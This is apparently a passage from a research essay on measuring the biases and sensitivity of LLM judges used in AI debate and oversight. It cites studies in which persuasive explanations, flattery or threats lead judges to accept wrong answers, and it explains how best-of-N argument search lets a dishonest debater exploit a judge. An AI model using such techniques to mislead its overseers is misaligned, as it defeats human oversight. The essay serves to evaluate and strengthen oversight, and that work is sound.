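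Identifying the particular questions on which a judge is biased takes more care. If a judge read each of 100 questions ten times and guessed at random every time, it would be right at most twice on about five of them. The experimenter should therefore collect fresh readings of any suspicious question before concluding that the judge is biased on it.

Real judges mix both patterns. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict on that pair. But each model gave the same verdict all 50 times on about 30% of pairs, while on another 28%, more than a fifth of its verdicts differed from the most common one. The majority of 11 verdicts matched the majority of all 50 about 95% of the time.

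Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the response labelled A on 21 of the 29 pairs, and interprets this as a bias towards the first position. But the paper uses "A" for one particular response in each pair as well, so the model may have favoured that response regardless of its position. Recording the order and the correct answer with every verdict avoids this ambiguity.

A judge that gives the same verdict every time may still be biased. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored above 0.95 for self-agreement on repeated readings, but chose the same position in about 69% and 63% of comparisons, respectively. High self-agreement was expected because the researchers had set the models' randomness to its minimum, which removes most of the noise but leaves the bias.

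### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists have long used signal detection theory to separate two reasons why an observer might make more mistakes. In this theory, a verifier forms an impression of how good each solution is and accepts those above some threshold. Correct solutions seem better on average than incorrect ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the groups' averages in standard deviations. The criterion is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative criterion means the verifier accepts readily.

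*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas. With A and W again standing for the rates at which the verifier accepts correct and wrong solutions, they are

d′ = z(A) − z(W) and criterion = −½ [z(A) + z(W)].

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. d′ is not the truth signal d, and the criterion, which psychologists usually write as c, is unrelated to the pull c towards a false answer.

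Two invented changes to the same verifier show the difference. Accuracy assumes that half of the solutions are correct.

| Verifier | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | d′ | Criterion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 | 75% |
| **More lenient** | 91% | 49% | 1.37 | −0.66 | 71% |
| **Less able to discriminate** | 66% | 46% | 0.50 | −0.16 | 60% |

Both changes make the verifier accept nearly half of the wrong solutions. The lenient verifier can still tell correct solutions from wrong ones and only needs a stricter threshold. The verifier in the last row has lost much of the information that separates them, so moving its threshold would only exchange one kind of error for another. A prover would also lose more of its incentive to be correct with this verifier, because the gap between the two acceptance rates shrinks from 0.50 to 0.20, but only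 to 0.42 with the lenient one.

A feature that moves only the criterion helps correct and wrong solutions equally on this scale, so its effect is truth-independent. A feature that changes d′ helps one group more than the other. This change is equivalent to the interaction i, except that the logistic model uses log-odds and signal detection theory uses the normal curve. If one counts "the first speaker is right" as the signal in a debate, order bias shifts the criterion.

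The formulas assume that the judge's impressions of correct and wrong solutions are equally spread. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) recommends also fitting a model in which the spreads may differ. If impressions of wrong solutions vary one and a half times as much as those of correct ones, relaxing the threshold can raise the calculated d′ from 1.33 to 1.67 even though the impressions haven't changed. Graded verdicts, such as "probably correct" and "definitely correct", help detect unequal spreads because each boundary between grades acts as a separate threshold.

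In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a crossed design to test whether descriptions of careful work mislead model judges. Five models judged recommendations for 19 tasks, such as finding a French restaurant in Nashville that met several requirements. Each recommendation had a correct and a wrong version, and each version appeared with four levels of detail about how another model had supposedly checked it. The judges also saw customer reviews, which always included the evidence against the wrong choice.

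More detailed accounts of the checking made the judges stricter. When the reviews didn't name the restaurants they described, the judges rejected 39% of correct recommendations with no account and 60% with the most detailed one. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, but d′, which measures how well the judges told good recommendations from bad ones, rose from 2.42 to 2.68. The judges had mainly become more suspicious, which one couldn't tell from accuracy alone.

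The experiment is weaker evidence about sensitivity than these figures suggest, because the judges caught almost every error. They missed about four of 285 wrong recommendations when given no account and none when given the most detailed one, so the rise in d′ depends on only a few verdicts. With subtler errors, a confident account might have misled the judges more easily. The effect also varied by model. Qwen3-Next-80B went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, while the effect was small for two versions of Claude Opus.

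### Plausible explanations and fourteen judges

Explanations can also make judges more lenient. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models that read both images and text judge answers to 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models hallucinate. 84 answers were correct and 96 were wrong. The researchers kept each image, question and answer the same and changed only the explanation, which was 80 to 100 words long.

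| Explanation | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Change in criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 57.6% | 76.7% | – |
| **Plain justification** | 70.3% | 87.4% | −0.39 |
| **Step-by-step reasoning** | 71.4% | 88.3% | −0.45 |
| **Deliberately persuasive argument** | 70.1% | 87.4% | −0.39 |

All three kinds of explanation made the judges accept more answers, whether right or wrong. The average change in d′ was only +0.04 to +0.09, with confidence intervals that include zero. The additional correct acceptances nearly offset the additional wrong ones, so accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. Gemma 3-27B's accuracy rose, even though the share of wrong answers it rejected fell by 8 to 10 points.

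The effect depended on what the explanation said. Generic text about "key visual elements" made judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made them much stricter. Even on a separate set of questions, where the judges' own answers were 93% accurate on average, persuasive arguments lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

On average, explanations had a nearly truth-independent effect, but sensitivity rose for about half of the judges and fell for the others. The effect also varied by kind of question. Plain justifications raised d′, calculated from the average acceptance rates, from 0.52 to 0.76 on charts and lowered it from 0.86 to 0.71 on the pictures that invite imagined details. With about 60 questions of each kind, these differences may be due to chance. If they are real, a prover could gain more from explaining its mistakes on one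 kind of question than on another.

A shift in criterion should be easier to correct than a loss of sensitivity, but a simple instruction doesn't reliably correct it. Cai and colleagues told ten of the judges to be conservative about accepting answers. Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate for wrong answers with persuasive explanations then rose by 22.7 percentage points, while InternVL3.5-8B's fell by 1 point.

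### Which way do the errors go?

The four counts used earlier to compute the Matthews correlation coefficient (TP, FP, TN and FN) form a confusion matrix, which separates endorsements of wrong solutions from rejections of right ones. Accuracy combines the two kinds of error. For example, if 50 of 100 solutions are right, a judge whose only errors are accepting 20 wrong solutions is 80% accurate, and so is a judge whose only errors are rejecting 20 right ones.

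The Matthews coefficient is also the same for both, at 0.65, so one still needs the two acceptance rates to see the direction of the errors. The coefficient is more useful than accuracy for identifying a judge that accepts everything. If 80 out of 100 solutions are right, such a judge is 80% accurate, but its coefficient is zero by convention.

The coefficient also depends on how many solutions are right. Writing π for that share and q for the share the judge accepts, it equals

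MCC = (A − W) · √(π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q))).

A judge who accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones has a coefficient of 0.61 when half of the solutions are right and 0.49 when 90% are. The coefficient can therefore fall during training because the prover improves, even if the judge gets no worse. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, accuracy changed by only a few points after the early stages, too little for this effect to explain much.

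Elasky and colleagues publish the full confusion matrix for each of their critics. The measures below are calculated from those matrices, counting a critic's agreement with a solution as acceptance.

| Critic | Task | Accuracy | MCC | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | Visual puzzles | 78% | 0.55 | 97% | 51% | 1.88 | −0.97 |
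| **Qwen3.5-35B** | Programming | 76% | 0.47 | 84% | 37% | 1.30 | −0.33 |

Opus and Qwen have similar accuracy as critics, and both accept right solutions at a rate 0.46 higher than wrong ones. But Opus missed half of the wrong solutions and almost never objected to a right one, while Qwen missed fewer wrong solutions but objected to one in six right ones. They were tested on different tasks, so we can't tell from these figures which model is the better critic.

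Like Opus, the judges in that study tended to err by endorsing wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models in four formats, and in 14 of the 20 settings, at least 70% of the judge's errors were of this kind. Four of the six exceptions came from the weakest pair, in which Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3.5-35B. The other two came from the visual puzzles, when Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the solution, with no defence or criticism. Those judges tried to solve the puzzle themselves and sometimes rejected a right solution because they had worked out a wrong rule.

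Gemini's results show how severe the problem could be. About 37.5% of the solutions it judged were wrong, and after hearing only the proposer's defence, it endorsed about half of those (18.3% of all cases).

A judge's bias isn't necessarily truth-correlated just because a large share of its errors are endorsements of wrong solutions. A lenient judge makes mostly such errors, because leniency does no harm when the solution is right. Even without a critic, Gemini accepted 99% of right solutions and 49% of wrong ones, so a typical wrong solution earned much less than a right one. These figures don't measure how often Gemini would accept the most convincing wrong solution that the proposer could find.

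### Searching for the worst case

These tests use ordinary arguments, but trained debaters use the most effective ones they can find. Best-of-N selection can imitate this by sampling several arguments for each answer and keeping the one the judge finds most persuasive.

The result depends on how much the arguments vary. For example, a judge might have a truth signal of 0.8, and persuasiveness might have a standard deviation of 0.3 among arguments for the true answer and 0.6 among arguments for the false one, since a liar has more freedom to invent. If persuasiveness is normally distributed, selecting the best argument on each side has the following effect.

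| Arguments written per side | Average gain, true side | Average gain, false side | Truth's log-odds | Truth's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 69% |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 58% |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.05 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.94 | −0.17 | 46% |

If the standard deviations were equal, selection would help both sides equally and the truth would still win 69% of the time. The trend across rows is therefore more informative than any single row. If the truth's advantage shrinks steadily as the search grows, the judge's errors are becoming truth-correlated, even if the truth still wins most of the time.

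Some arguments will be selected by luck. If a judge reads each of 100 false arguments three times, and each reading has a 30% chance of persuading it, about three of the arguments will succeed every time. New readings of the selected arguments give a fair estimate of how persuasive they are. Both sides also need the same search effort, or the test will measure the difference in effort.

An average over many arguments doesn't measure how often the best argument for a wrong answer would succeed. Cai and colleagues wrote 82 persuasive explanations for each answer, using 41 techniques such as flattery, threats and appeals to experts. On average, judges accepted 70% of the wrong answers. The share of wrong answers for which at least one of the 82 explanations would have worked could be anywhere from 70% to 100%. The judges also differed a lot in which techniques worked best on them, so a technique's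 average success rate is weak evidence of how well an opponent who knew a particular judge would do.

A search that finds nothing is only weak reassurance. If none of 300 sampled arguments persuades a judge of a falsehood, probably fewer than about 1% of arguments from the same source would do so. But training pushes a debater toward the rare arguments that succeed, and a more capable model may produce arguments that the tester's model never would. The test also has to include the questions that trained debaters choose to argue about.

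### When nobody has the answer key

Every method so far needs questions with known answers, but debate is meant for questions without them. Wei Dai raised this difficulty in 2025 about ε, the fraction of wrong judgments that Irving's protocol allows for. Irving suggested tuning ε to how much error the work can tolerate, but this doesn't measure how often the judge is wrong. He also suggested asking experts with more time, which could measure it. But he added that this helps only if developers know which distribution of questions to sample from, which is hard to determine.

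Comparing a judge with experts also misses the mistakes they share. Suppose a judge errs on 5% of questions, and the experts make the same mistakes on 3% of questions but are right on the rest. The comparison will show an error rate of 2%. The missing 3% are especially dangerous because debaters could exploit them without the experts noticing. Experts are still useful for finding a judge's more ordinary misconceptions, and a disagreement gives both sides a reason to recheck their answers.

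Developers can instead test the judge on proxy tasks, such as mathematics or programming, where they know the answers. But the judge may have misconceptions about the real task that never come up in the proxy. The answer key can also be wrong. When Elasky and colleagues audited BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 programming exercises, their models flagged problems in 646 of them. One exercise required a series covering a range of dates, including the first and last days. For 1 to 10 January, the series should have covered ten days, but the test accepted only nine. Two debaters wrote programs that returned ten, the judge accepted them, and the test marked them wrong.

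Such faults can reverse a conclusion about debate. In an earlier experiment on the original exercises, judges appeared to endorse 90% of wrong programs after a debate and 30% after seeing the program alone. Elasky and colleagues attribute this result to unclear instructions and faulty tests, not to debate itself. Models did most of the flagging, so the count of 646 is uncertain. In mathematics, the team also found that a critic had approved a solution without checking its most important step. The solution's final answer was right, so an answer key that contains only final answers would count the approval as a success.

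Consistency checks need no answer key. If a judge accepts both a claim and its negation, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. When this happens in 10% of pairs, at least 5% of the judge's verdicts are wrong, whatever the true answers are. The check gives only a minimum error rate, because a judge can be consistently wrong, as Claude Sonnet 4 was when its prompt contained a false belief.

Asking related questions makes the check more demanding. A judge who believes that summer comes when the Earth is near the Sun should expect Australia and Europe to have summer at the same time. If the judge also knows that Australians celebrate Christmas in hot weather, the contradiction reveals the misconception without anyone supplying the correct explanation. But if Bob has already persuaded the judge that the southern oceans delay the warming by half a year, the two beliefs are consistent and the judge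 passes the check.
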